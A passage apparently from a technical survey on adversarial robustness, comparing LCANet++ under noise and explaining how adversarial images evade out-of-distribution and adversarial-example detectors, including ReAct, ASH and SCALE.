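The tests with random noise avoid the problem of hidden gradients. With Gaussian noise of 0.05 added to the sound features, LCANet++ was 90.0% accurate and the ordinary network 85.6%. LCANet++ led only because it was more accurate on clean recordings. The noise lowered its accuracy by 5.0 points and the ordinary network's by only 1.0.

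The results were somewhat better with background noise in the recordings. At the highest noise level, LCANet++ lost 19.4 points of accuracy and the ordinary network lost 22.8. Adding LCA layers to a ResNet-18 made little difference, as its accuracy at that noise level was 85.3% with them and 84.7% without them.

### Attacks on detectors

To get an OOD image past a detector, an attacker has to make the detector score it like an in-distribution image. Natural outliers often have unusual logits or features, but an attacker can search for an OOD image with ordinary logits and features.

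Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a detector that Roth and colleagues had designed to flag adversarial images. The detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits change, on the premise that adversarial images are less stable. Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10.

The attacks in that paper had produced images with abnormal logits. Some made the network extremely confident, and others stopped just past the boundary between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues instead produced images whose logits resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector flagged 17% of them when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten, because the combined test needed looser thresholds to avoid extra false alarms. A stronger version of the attack fooled the classifier every time and reduced the detection rate to 0%,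 below the rate of false alarms on ordinary images.

The energy score has the same weakness in principle, because it depends only on the logits. If an attacker alters an image of a truck so that it produces the same logits as an image of a familiar cat, the two images have the same energy score.

Methods that use distances between features are not necessarily safer. Athalye and colleagues examined a detector by Ma and colleagues that uses the distances from an input to its neighbours. The detector missed high-confidence adversarial images, even when the attack ignored the detector. Ma and colleagues had not intended it as a defence.

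An attacker can even start from noise, as Meinke and Hein did in their tests of detectors without a guarantee.

An attack designed for an unshaped network might fail against activation shaping such as ReAct, because two images with equal logits before clipping can have different logits afterwards. An attacker who knows the shaping rule can target the shaped score. The attacker can also imitate a familiar image's penultimate activations, which would defeat every shaping rule, just as feature collapse does.

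In a wide layer, an attacker could also produce high confidence without any abnormal activation by driving many units that favour one class up to ReAct's ceiling but not beyond it. Clipping would then leave the image's score unchanged.

The OpenOOD comparisons of ReAct, ASH and SCALE use natural images, so they do not measure resistance to such attacks. Testing ASH would need particular care because its pruning, like k-WTA, makes the logits jump when one unit replaces another among those kept. SCALE's ratio does not jump, because the two units have equal activations when one replaces the other, so the sum of the largest activations stays the same.
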